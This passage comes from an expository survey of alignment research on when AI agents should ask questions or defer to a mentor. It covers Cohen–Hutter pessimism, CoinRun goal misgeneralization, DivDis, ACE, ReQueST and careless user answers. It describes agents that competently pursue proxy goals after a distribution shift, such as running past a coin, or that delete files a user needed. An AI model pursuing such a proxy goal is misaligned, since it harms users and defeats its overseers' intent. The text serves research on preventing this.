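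Experience may never correct the agent either. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members pray before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip a prayer, so they never see evidence against the belief. A file-cleaning agent could get stuck similarly if the damage from its deletions appears months later in another team's work and the agent hears only that its user is satisfied. Each job would then seem to confirm that its questions were good enough.

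### Questions that stay inside the task frame

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, that existing assistants work within an assumed task frame, meaning the goals, relevant considerations and measures of success that a system takes as given. A clarifying question can fill a blank in the frame, but may not reveal that the frame itself is incomplete. An agent's low uncertainty therefore doesn't show that it has considered everything relevant. For example, it may be rightly confident that its user wants the duplicates gone when neither of them has thought about the script.

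Kaur and colleagues sorted published systems by the kinds of ignorance they can handle. Systems that ask clarifying questions did best. They could bring out what users knew but had not said, and they were the only type to earn even partial credit for unknown unknowns. These grades come from a reading of the literature, not an experiment.

The argument is strongest for a system that fills in a fixed form. A language model could bring up scheduled scripts even if nobody had mentioned them, but the agents that Huang and colleagues tested rarely asked about missing constraints.

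Kaur and colleagues want agents to ask about considerations that nobody has raised yet, but they don't give a method for finding such questions. Their advice to keep actions reversible while the agent's understanding is weak is more immediately usable. Suppose permanently deleting a file carries a 2% chance of an unknown problem with a loss of 100, for an expected loss of 2. If moving the file to a holding folder adds 0.5 in inconvenience but reduces the damage to 5, because someone can restore the file, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.6.

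This works only if somebody notices the problem in time. If the agent empties the folder every month, it could destroy the file well before the quarterly script next needs it.

### Features the user has never heard of

Sometimes the user doesn't know something that the agent knows or could easily look up. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) studies this in shopping, where a first-time hiker may not know that the depth of a boot's tread affects which ground they can walk on safely. Asking this person what tread depth they want is useless until someone explains why it matters.

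Their model of users, CoPref, divides the features of a product into three types, using terms from economics:

- A *search feature* is one the user can state a preference about when asked, such as price or size.
- An *experience feature* is one where the user recognises what they like only after seeing examples.
- A *credence feature* needs an explanation first, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric.

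Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features, such as neckline and material, by stating a preference, asking for examples or asking for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, although 28% had described themselves as very familiar with sweaters. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for explanations.

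Only gender fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on one list of features that need explaining. The study counted any preference a participant wrote down, so it shows that examples and explanations usually produced an answer, but not that the person would have been happy with the resulting sweater. An explanation can also push people towards a particular preference.

The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated users shopping for clothes, films or books. Each simulated user had a target item, taken from a real customer's history, but at first knew only a few of the preferences that pointed to it. An agent could talk to the user for up to five turns before searching the catalogue and recommending five items. It succeeded if the user then picked the target.

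Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. None of the five models scored above 56% in any of the three product areas. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when users could answer any question about their preferences and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations, so much of its difficulty came from features that questions alone could not bring out.

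No model explained technical features without being prompted, and none uncovered more than 54% of a user's preferences on average. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm things they had already said clearly. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers showed users complete catalogue descriptions of example items instead of the model's own descriptions.

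The success rates depend heavily on how the simulated users work. Saracay and colleagues assigned features to the three types based on customers' past purchases, not what those customers knew. For books, this made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 users, even though most real readers could name an author they like. The language model that interpreted the agents' questions was also only 74% accurate. CoShop is therefore good evidence that agents ask when they should explain, but it doesn't reliably measure how often real shoppers would end up with the wrong item.

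Every feature in CoShop is also in the catalogue. If the shared drive had a similar record of which programs read which files, the agent could find the script and explain the problem to the user. Without such a record, better explanations would not help.

### Handing a decision to a mentor

An agent can also ask what to do instead of what the user wants. It asks a *mentor*, a person or system that can tell it the right action, though asking has a downside. A mentor can avoid a danger without being able to describe it. For example, an office manager who never deletes anything from the finance folder out of habit would protect the sales script without having heard of it.

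*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised pessimistic agent. The agent assigns probabilities to many *world-models*, which are hypotheses about what its actions will lead to and how much reward they will bring. A setting β, such as 0.95, controls its pessimism. The agent takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and prefers the plan with the highest score.

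The agent decides whether to ask by randomly drawing one world-model and one model of how the mentor behaves, according to their probabilities. It calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. If the result exceeds the agent's worst case by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's best worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward.

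Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has not happened before, such as the deletion of a file that a script needs:

chance that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 - (1 - β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and c measures how w compares with the probability it gives to a variant in which everything is the same until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can count against the variant. If β is high enough, the variant stays among the models the agent takes into account, and any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the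 mentor, even if nobody has told it what E is.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.2 and c is 0.01, then β = 0.99 gives a bound below zero, which guarantees nothing. Raising β to 0.9999 gives a bound of 95%. A designer would also struggle to choose β in advance, because c depends on an event that nobody has identified.

The results rest on several assumptions:

- The agent gives some probability to the true world-model and to the mentor's actual way of behaving.
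- A program could detect E from the record of the agent's actions and observations, within set limits on time and memory. The agent's world-models include every one that fits within related limits.
- The true rewards always stay above some fixed positive amount.
- The agent has enough computing power. Cohen and Hutter say that the calculation is practical only for very simple sets of world-models.

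The safety guarantee also covers only the agent's own actions. The mentor may still cause E, which is a serious possibility with an unknown unknown. Suppose the mentor is the user who has never heard of the script. The agent defers to the user, who deletes the file, and the sales figures fail even though the theorem holds. If the user is satisfied and the agent keeps receiving rewards, the agent also gets evidence against the variant in which such a deletion is disastrous, and so loses its reason to avoid deleting similar files in future. An administrator who manages the company's scheduled scripts would be a much better mentor for this task.

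### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Cohen and Hutter's results don't establish how quickly the agent becomes competent or stops asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give explicit rates for a different agent. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm. They multiply together the chances of avoiding it in each round, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own.

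Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds has regret approaching 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks too rarely never learns the safe action in most of them, so it must guess, and the small risks from wrong guesses accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain.

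The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give it two rules for asking:

1. In each round, it asks with a small fixed probability. It uses the answers to give more weight to the candidate policies that agree with the mentor, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy according to these weights and looks at the action that policy recommends. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that one is too different from the present, it asks.

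The first rule limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the second limits the harm when it does. Together they ensure that both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

The share of rounds with a question can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit over a million rounds is about 100,000 questions with one number per situation and about 720,000 with ten. With ten numbers, halving the limit on the share of rounds with a question would take over four trillion times as many rounds. A real agent might need far fewer questions than these upper limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

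The guarantee needs the following conditions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, and answers whenever the agent asks. For low regret to mean safety, the mentor must also be almost always safe.
- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class must be learnable in a precise sense, which in one version of the theorem also requires that situations are not too concentrated on a few special cases.
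- The agent knows roughly how many rounds there will be, since its settings depend on this number.
- The mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in any similar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. The loss in safety can be at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is some fixed number.

The agent never needs to observe how risky its actions were, which is an advantage when the first visible sign of danger might be the catastrophe itself. But it relies on its measure of similarity. Suppose it describes each file by size, age and date of last use, and the mentor is now the administrator who knows about the script. The administrator has approved deleting an old 2 MB duplicate. The agent then finds another, which the script needs and the administrator would keep. If the script's activity doesn't update the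 date of last use, the two files can look identical to the agent. It then treats the situation as familiar and deletes the second file without asking.

Local generalization fails here because the distance between the files is zero, so the condition allows no loss of safety, however large L is. If the files differed slightly in size, a large enough L would satisfy the condition, but the limit on regret grows in proportion to L and could become too weak to be useful.

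Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent needs only the distances between situations and doesn't have to know which features determine them. They suggest that an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances. A detector trained on file contents and access logs might well flag the second file as unusual. One given only size, age and date of last use would not, so the agent would never consult the administrator who could have saved the file.

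## Goals that agree in every case seen so far and part later

Suppose the company trained its file-cleaning agent on records of 200 past cleanups. In every one, the duplicates were exactly the files that nobody had used for a year, so the records fit both deleting duplicates (goal A) and deleting unused files (goal B). This month the drive holds a duplicate that somebody opened yesterday and the only copy of an unused three-year-old contract. Under goal A the agent would delete the duplicate and keep the contract, while under goal B it would do the reverse.

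The agent can't find out which goal is right by asking about past cleanups. By Bayes' rule, an answer changes the odds between two goals only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If the agent asks "Was it right to delete this file in March?", the reply is the same under both goals, so the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3 no matter how many such questions it asks. Each one is worth 0 and uses up 1 unit of the user's patience. Asking "Should I delete the duplicate that somebody opened yesterday?" separates A from B at once and is worth the full 9.

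The agent could also ask, "Do you want me to delete duplicates or unused files?" This is still a question about cases outside the records, since both goals give the same result for every case in them. To ask it, the agent must first notice that both goals fit the records. Here the drive already contains a file that should be deleted under one goal and kept under the other. When no such case has turned up yet, the agent has to imagine one.

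*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the same point about machine learning in general. Any two functions with very low average error on the training distribution give nearly identical predictions on cases from that distribution, so testing them on held-out data from it doesn't distinguish them either. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, pass its tests, and then do worse on patients whose treatment has not begun.

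Such a change between the situations in training and those in use is called a *distribution shift*.

### Doubt about a boundary and doubt about a concept

In an old machine learning fable, a neural network is trained to spot enemy tanks in photographs of a forest. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and the rest on cloudy days, so the network learns only to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, uses this fable to show that a system can ask many questions and still fail to ask the most important one.

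Suppose the tank pictures have a brightness between 70 and 90, and the empty ones between 20 and 40. The network has learned the rule "bright means tank" and is uncertain only about where between 40 and 70 to draw the line. It therefore generates an image of random pixels with brightness 55 for the user to label as tank or no tank. The user doesn't know why this image was chosen and truthfully answers "no tank". The network tries 62 and then 66, and gets the same answer. These true answers narrow the range for the line to between 66 and 70, which reduces the network's uncertainty and entrenches the brightness rule.

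A picture of an empty forest in bright sunshine would have shown that the network's rule was wrong. The network doesn't query the user about that picture because the rule already classifies it with confidence. A person looking at the same photographs might notice that they fit several ideas, such as tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and ask which one the user meant. Yudkowsky proposes that a system should check whether more than one plausible concept fits the examples before it refines the boundary of any one concept.

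A model's ordinary uncertainty can sometimes lead it to ask about the cases where two goals differ. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested image classifiers that requested labels for the pictures they were least sure about. In one test, the classifiers had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. Classifiers pretrained on a large collection of other images asked disproportionately about the mismatched pictures, such as a landbird over water. Their accuracy on balanced test data was 11 points higher than with randomly chosen questions, and they needed a fifth as many labels to reach the same accuracy. Without pretraining, classifiers gained nothing from asking about uncertain pictures, or did worse.

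Tamkin and colleagues found that the pretrained networks represented bird type and background as much more cleanly separate features, which may explain the difference. A network that has both features can be uncertain which one to use. But the pool of pictures also included some mismatched birds to ask about, whereas the fable's photographs include no tank under a cloudy sky.

### Could a capable system work out the difference?

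Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that a moderately sophisticated system could probably infer what was going on and, given a new kind of image and two proposed labels, predict what a human would say about them. If so, the difficulty lies in the system's motivation rather than its skill at induction. Designers would need to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems work, including when they should ask.

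But this may assume the problem is already solved. A system that has to learn from examples what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", can't rely on a finished understanding of users while it is still learning. It could use easy early inferences to guide harder later ones. The designer would then have to work out how this bootstrapping proceeds and how far to trust the earliest inferences, since an error in them would affect all the inferences that depend on them.

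Language models have weakened the rejoinder, because they learn a lot about people from text before anyone trains them for a particular job. The models that recognised most of the ambiguous trivia questions but seldom asked about them fit Christiano's diagnosis well. But his reply doesn't help with a system whose training never taught it the concept it would need. Researchers have found something close to that in a simple video game.

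### Agents trained into a single goal

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Reinforcement learning* trains an agent to play by rewarding it for results, in this case 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the end skilfully, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it ran past the coin and went to the end.

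"Go to the end" is a *proxy goal*: it matches the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal after a distribution shift has made that goal differ from the intended one. In the training levels, the agent's behaviour is close to the best for both the intended reward R and the proxy reward R′. In the new levels, it is still close to the best for R′ but far from the best for R.

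The word "competent" matters because an agent can also fail by losing its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that learns to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. If the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. If they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows the new partner just as skilfully and collects penalties.

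The CoinRun agent's problem differs from that of the file-cleaning agent, which had a reason to ask because it gave both A and B some probability. The CoinRun agent keeps no list of goals. Training shaped its behaviour towards one goal, and it behaves much as an agent would if it gave "go to the end" a probability of 1. Such an agent has no reason to ask about its goal, because it gives every other goal a probability of zero. It may still be unsure about a move, such as whether to jump, without being unsure about its goal.

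An agent may show no sign of confusion when goals that agreed in training conflict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then tested them in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairings. The training didn't determine what the agents should do in these tests. Brown and Young used some of the pairings to score each object for each agent, and in 90% of the other pairings the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually counted for more than colour, so an agent trained to fetch red crosses would probably prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Agents later trained for a second goal also kept some of their preference for features of the first. Because the agents behaved so consistently, an observer who didn't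 know the intended goal would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

A developer who foresees that two goals will diverge can train the agent on cases where they do. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that, in a repetition of the CoinRun experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for such levels by training the agent where its score falls furthest below the best achievable. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores works less well, because some levels allow only a low score however the agent plays, and these teach it nothing about its goal. Both methods need a source of levels in which the coin can move, and a developer who never thinks of moving it has no more way than the agent to tell that the goals differ.

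### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent with a proxy goal could avoid failure by asking for help, which to their knowledge nobody had studied before. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of the levels with random coins. At each step it either chose its own move or asked the mentor to choose that one move.

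The researchers began with the idea that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should be unsure what to do. A network of this kind gives every possible action a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the agent draws its action from those. They tried five measures of uncertainty:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the highest raw score
- the probability of the action the agent had drawn
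- the raw score of that action
- the entropy of the whole set of probabilities

The agent asked for help when one of the first four measures fell below its threshold, or when the entropy rose above its own. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from values recorded in the training levels. They did not set a penalty for asking, because it would vary so much between applications, and compared methods that asked equally often.

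A threshold that would have made the agent ask on 20% of steps in the training levels made it ask on about 20% of steps in the new ones. By these measures, the agent was hardly any less certain overall after the coin had moved.

All five measures raised the success rate above that of the agent playing alone, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and seldom when it came to the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became uncertain only when it reached the wall and the level did not end as usual. In CoinRun the mentor can then turn the character round and go back, but an agent that asks only after deleting files might not be able to recover them.

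They next tried to detect unusual observations directly with Deep SVDD, which learns to map observations from the training levels into a small sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw screen image, and the other used the agent's internal features, the numbers in the next-to-last layer of its network. Internal features worked clearly better than the action-based measures. Raw images worked only barely better than those measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

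Then they compared all of these methods with asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking did significantly better than the five measures of uncertainty and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random questions are spread over the whole level, so some of them come before the agent has gone wrong. Suppose the coin is within reach for five steps, and one good move from the mentor during that time is enough to collect it. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps has a 67% chance of asking at least once in those five, while an agent that asks only at the wall has no chance. The detector based on internal features also triggered requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

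### What the agent had not learned to see

To find out how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the new levels, an advantage that a real agent wouldn't have. Each policy decided only whether the agent or the mentor should make the next move. In different ways, both did far better than every other method, and better even than the mentor playing alone.

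| What the policy received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given the raw image consistently asked the mentor for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy given the internal features asked for help near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. Many coins in these levels lay on ledges, so a policy that couldn't detect coins could still do well by asking for help with the jumps.

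The likely explanation is that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. During training, running right always led to the reward, so the agent didn't need to detect the coin. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because some trace of the coin might exist in an earlier layer or in a form that the second policy failed to pick up. The ledge strategy may also have worked too well for the second policy to learn another. The study covered only one game and one training algorithm.

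If the explanation is right, no rule that uses those features to decide when to ask can identify the moment when the agent reaches the coin. Even a clear answer, such as "get the coin", would not help this agent, because it would have nothing to connect the instruction to. The mentor in the experiment avoided this problem by choosing the agent's moves, but the agent carried them out without learning from them, so it would run right again at the next level.

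*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, penalizes each move the expert makes and averages the results over a range of penalty sizes. The paper compared 23 ways of deciding when the agent should hand over control and when it should take it back. None performed best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several.

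Choosing among the candidate rules might have been part of the trouble, because the agent had no access to the new environments or the expert beforehand. To choose without that access, Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weakened agent, let the original agent act as its expert, and kept whichever rule for asking did best in the familiar environments. Choosing the rule perfectly made little difference in most environments, but replacing the rules with policies trained on the new environments brought large gains in 10 of the 19. Thresholds on uncertainty or unfamiliarity therefore seem too simple, however well tuned.

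The result about representation also held. Among policies trained on the new environments, those given raw observations did better than those limited to the agent's internal information in 15 of the 19. Training an agent only to do a task by itself apparently does little to teach it when it needs help. These environments involve many kinds of change, such as larger mazes and harder levels, so the benchmark is evidence about distribution shift in general more than about proxy goals. The benchmark also used only programs as experts.

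### Stopping where the possible policies disagree

An agent could also keep several policies and stop when they recommend different actions. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, develop this idea for an agent that learns by imitating an expert. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, has the following steps in its simplest form:

1. Collect the expert's actions in the training environment, and keep every policy that matches all of them.
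2. Pick one of these policies to act on.
3. Choose a small set of the others as *validators*, using recordings of the expert in the new environment that show the situations but not the actions.
4. Act for as long as every validator agrees with the chosen policy, and stop at the first disagreement.

In CoinRun, the goals "run to the end" and "fetch the coin" would both pass step 1. They first lead to different moves somewhere near the coin, so an agent using one to check the other would stop there rather than at the wall.

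The agent doesn't know which surviving policy is the expert's, so the validators have to catch a disagreement between the chosen policy and any of them. A few validators are enough. If ten validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool of policies, then by symmetry the chance that the challenger disagrees with the chosen policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 11. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to turn this into a guarantee against every possible challenger, on average over a suitable random choice of validators. The number of validators depends on how much risk the designer accepts, not on the length of the task or the number of policies.

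With enough data, the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. In a second version of the guarantee, the agent hands over to the expert instead of stopping, and it rarely leaves the expert with a situation that can't be repaired. Unlike the earlier guarantees with a mentor, both versions work without a measure of how similar two situations are.

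The basic version assumes that the expert's policy is among those the agent considers, although the guarantees weaken gradually if it is only close to one of them. A set of policies that can't detect the coin would contain no useful validator. The theory also gives no general limit on how often the agent stops in the new environment, so an agent that stops immediately on nearly every new level could satisfy its guarantees.

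The recordings in step 3 may also be hard to get. Goel and colleagues give the example of dashcam footage from a new city, which shows where good drivers went but not how they steered. For the shared drive, the equivalent would be recordings of an administrator cleaning the new drive. Those would show which files disappeared, so the agent could probably infer the goal directly from them.

### Building rival hypotheses

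The validators come from a list of policies supplied in advance. DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, instead trains a network to produce rival ways to fit its training data. In their example, a classifier that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand could be sorting by animal or by background.

DivDis gives one network several outputs, or *heads*, each of which makes its own prediction. In the first stage it trains all the heads to label the known pictures correctly. It also gives them a set of unlabelled pictures from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand, and trains the heads to make different predictions there. In simplified form, training minimises:

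errors of all heads on labelled cases + λ × statistical dependence between the heads on unlabelled cases

The number λ sets how much weight the difference between heads gets. Lee and colleagues aim for independent predictions rather than opposite ones, because a head that always predicted the opposite of another would be using the same feature. If one head predicts "cow", that should give no information about what the other predicts.

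In the second stage, the system finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most and asks a person to label a few. It keeps the head that labels the most of these correctly. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert could be enough to decide which head to keep.

Lee and colleagues tested this on bird pictures in which every labelled waterbird was over water and every labelled landbird over land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis with two heads reached 82% accuracy, compared with 35% for two networks trained separately in the ordinary way. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128. In another test, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, one label was enough to pick the better head.

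The results were weaker on a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour was correlated with gender. DivDis scored 55% on the worst group. A competing method scored 81% when the researchers tuned it with labels showing each picture's group, but 41% without those labels.

If the unlabelled pictures contained no cows on sand, the two rules would agree on them too, and nothing would lead the heads to learn different rules. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis works best when the true rule and the misleading one agree on half the unlabelled cases. D-BAT, a similar method that pushes its hypotheses to disagree on every unlabelled case, works best when the two rules never agree there. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the share of cases where the rules agree moved away from a method's optimum.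 A developer would struggle to choose between the methods, since measuring that share requires already knowing both rules.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best combination of network design and earlier training instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Raising the number of hypotheses above two made no meaningful difference, which is disappointing because a longer list might be expected to include the right rule more often. If the first stage misses the rule the user has in mind, the labels in the second stage can only help select the best of the wrong ones.

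### One question in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied rival hypotheses to the agent that runs past the coin. This work is part of a programme that *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes as safely extending a concept or goal from the setting where it was defined to a more general one.

Their system, ACE, first learned from levels with the coin at the right, where it had data on which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with coins in random places, without receiving any rewards, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing the two sets of images, it produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The system can show a person one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and ask which is correct, a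 question that takes a single bit of information to answer.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the resulting agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with or without jumping | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person picked the coin | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often a character bumps into the coin by accident. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right wall while the ACE agent turned back for the coin, which is good evidence that their goals differed. About half of ACE's gain over ordinary training came from pursuing both possible goals at once, before it asked any questions. This compromise suits a game in which the character can usually do both, but on the shared drive, deleting every file that either A or B would delete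 is worse than choosing A or B alone.

ACE avoided the trouble that Trinh and colleagues found because it built its hypotheses from images rather than from the features of an agent that had already learned to ignore the coin. The comparison somewhat favours ACE, because after the question it trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward, whereas the ordinary agent had no practice there. ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell why it found the coin in this game or whether it would find the right hypothesis in a less tidy one.

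A language model might supply rival hypotheses in words. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with programs that classify text, has a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. The model also writes a short logical test for each pattern, which a computer can run on any text. Something similar could work for files. A model that proposed "nobody has used the file for a year" as a rival to "the file is a duplicate" could run both tests on the 200 past cleanups, find that they always give the same result, and then search the current drive for a file on which the results differ. This would draw on the general knowledge that Christiano had in mind, although the model would still have to think of the right rival.

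### Making up the missing case

If nobody has met a case that separates the goals, the system has to invent one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, using the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train run on or divert it to another track. Some people would always minimise deaths, and others would refuse to divert the train towards anyone. Both groups would make the same choice if either track is empty, or if the train's current track has fewer people on it than the other. They differ only in the rare case where there is someone on the other track and more people on the current one.

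ReQueST learns a model of how the environment behaves from random exploration, then uses it to construct imaginary sequences of events. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Calculating the true value of each question would take too much computing, so the method looks for four kinds of sequence: those for which several copies of its reward model give conflicting predictions, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like the sequences already shown to the user.

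Asking the user about the outcome the agent predicts is best is especially relevant when the agent has a proxy goal, because the agent can ask without having any doubt. If a CoinRun agent had to show its idea of a perfect game in a level with the coin in the middle, it would show the character standing at the far wall, and the user could object.

In a simple navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The older methods learned to recognise none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The designer has to decide how realistic the imaginary cases should be. If they are too unrealistic, the user can't make sense of them, but if they are too realistic, the system stays close to what it has already seen and may never reach the case that matters.

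*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classifier's current rule. Its method, CFKD, edits a picture until the classifier changes its label, then shows a teacher both versions and asks whether the thing being classified has really changed. In the tank fable, CFKD might brighten a picture of an empty forest until the network labelled it a tank. The user would say there was still no tank, and CFKD would add the picture to the training data with the correct label. This picture would be a counterexample to the network's rule, whereas the pixel fields in the fable only shifted the rule's boundary.

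One of the five tests of CFKD used microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. The classifier was supposed to recognise growing follicles by their layers of cells, but it relied on size, because growing follicles are usually larger. CFKD raised its accuracy, averaged equally over large and small follicles of both types, from 66% to 84%. On two artificial sets of images, CFKD still worked when the misleading feature matched the label in every training picture. Many other methods need some training pictures in which the two disagree.

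CFKD depends heavily on the program that edits the pictures. When Bender and colleagues substituted three older programs, none improved accuracy on a set of cancer slides, and two lowered it. CFKD also depends on the teacher. Most experiments used an automatic teacher trained on data without the misleading correlation, although a human teacher also helped in a test with simple squares. In that test, a teacher that accepted or rejected the edited pictures at random reduced the classifier to guessing after one round.

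## Users who answer carelessly

A real user will seldom answer as badly as the random teacher in the test of CFKD, but may well be busy with something else when the agent's question appears. A *careless answer* is one the user gives without paying enough attention for it to reflect what they want. It can lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal even when the right one is on the agent's list and the question distinguishes it from the others.

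Users can answer carelessly in several ways, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Some users misread the question or click the wrong button, which produces random errors. Others always choose the first option, or whichever one the agent has marked as the default. Still others have no opinion until asked and make one up on the spot.

### Random errors

Suppose the user of the shared drive picks the right option with probability q, whichever goal they have. Asking and then following the answer has an expected value of 10q - 20(1 - q) - 1 = 30q - 21. Acting on goal A without asking still has an expected value of 1.

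| Chance that the answer is right (q) | Ask and follow the answer | Act on A unasked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.60 | -3 | 1 |

Asking beats acting unasked only if q exceeds about 0.73. An agent that knew q was 0.6 would not be harmed, because it would act on its own guess of A, which is right 70% of the time, instead of asking. The harm comes when the agent misjudges the user. If it assumes q is 0.95 when q is really 0.6, it expects 7.5 but gets -3 on average, which is 4 worse than if it had never asked. The proof that a free, true answer never lowers the expected result does not apply here, because the answer may be false and the agent trusts it too much.

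Higher stakes lower the threshold only slightly. If a wrong guess makes the outcome L units worse than a right one, asking is worthwhile only when the answer's reliability, q, is above 0.7 + 1/L. Raising L from 30 to 300 lowers the threshold from 0.733 to 0.703. It never falls below 0.7, because an answer less reliable than the agent's own guess is not worth following, whatever the stakes.

### Always taking the first option

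Now suppose the agent asks "A or B?" and the user always picks whatever comes first. The reply is "A" under either goal, so it carries no information. An agent that believes answers are 95% reliable still revises its probabilities:

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.98

The agent's confidence in A has risen from 0.70 to 0.98 without any evidence. That is above the 0.97 at which it stops asking, and an agent this confident may also discount a later correction. If it had listed B first, the same user would have said "B". The agent's confidence in B would have risen from 0.30 to 0.89, and it would have deleted the unused files, for an expected result of -12 after the cost of asking. The order of the options would have determined which files the company lost, even though the agent did not intend to get a particular answer.

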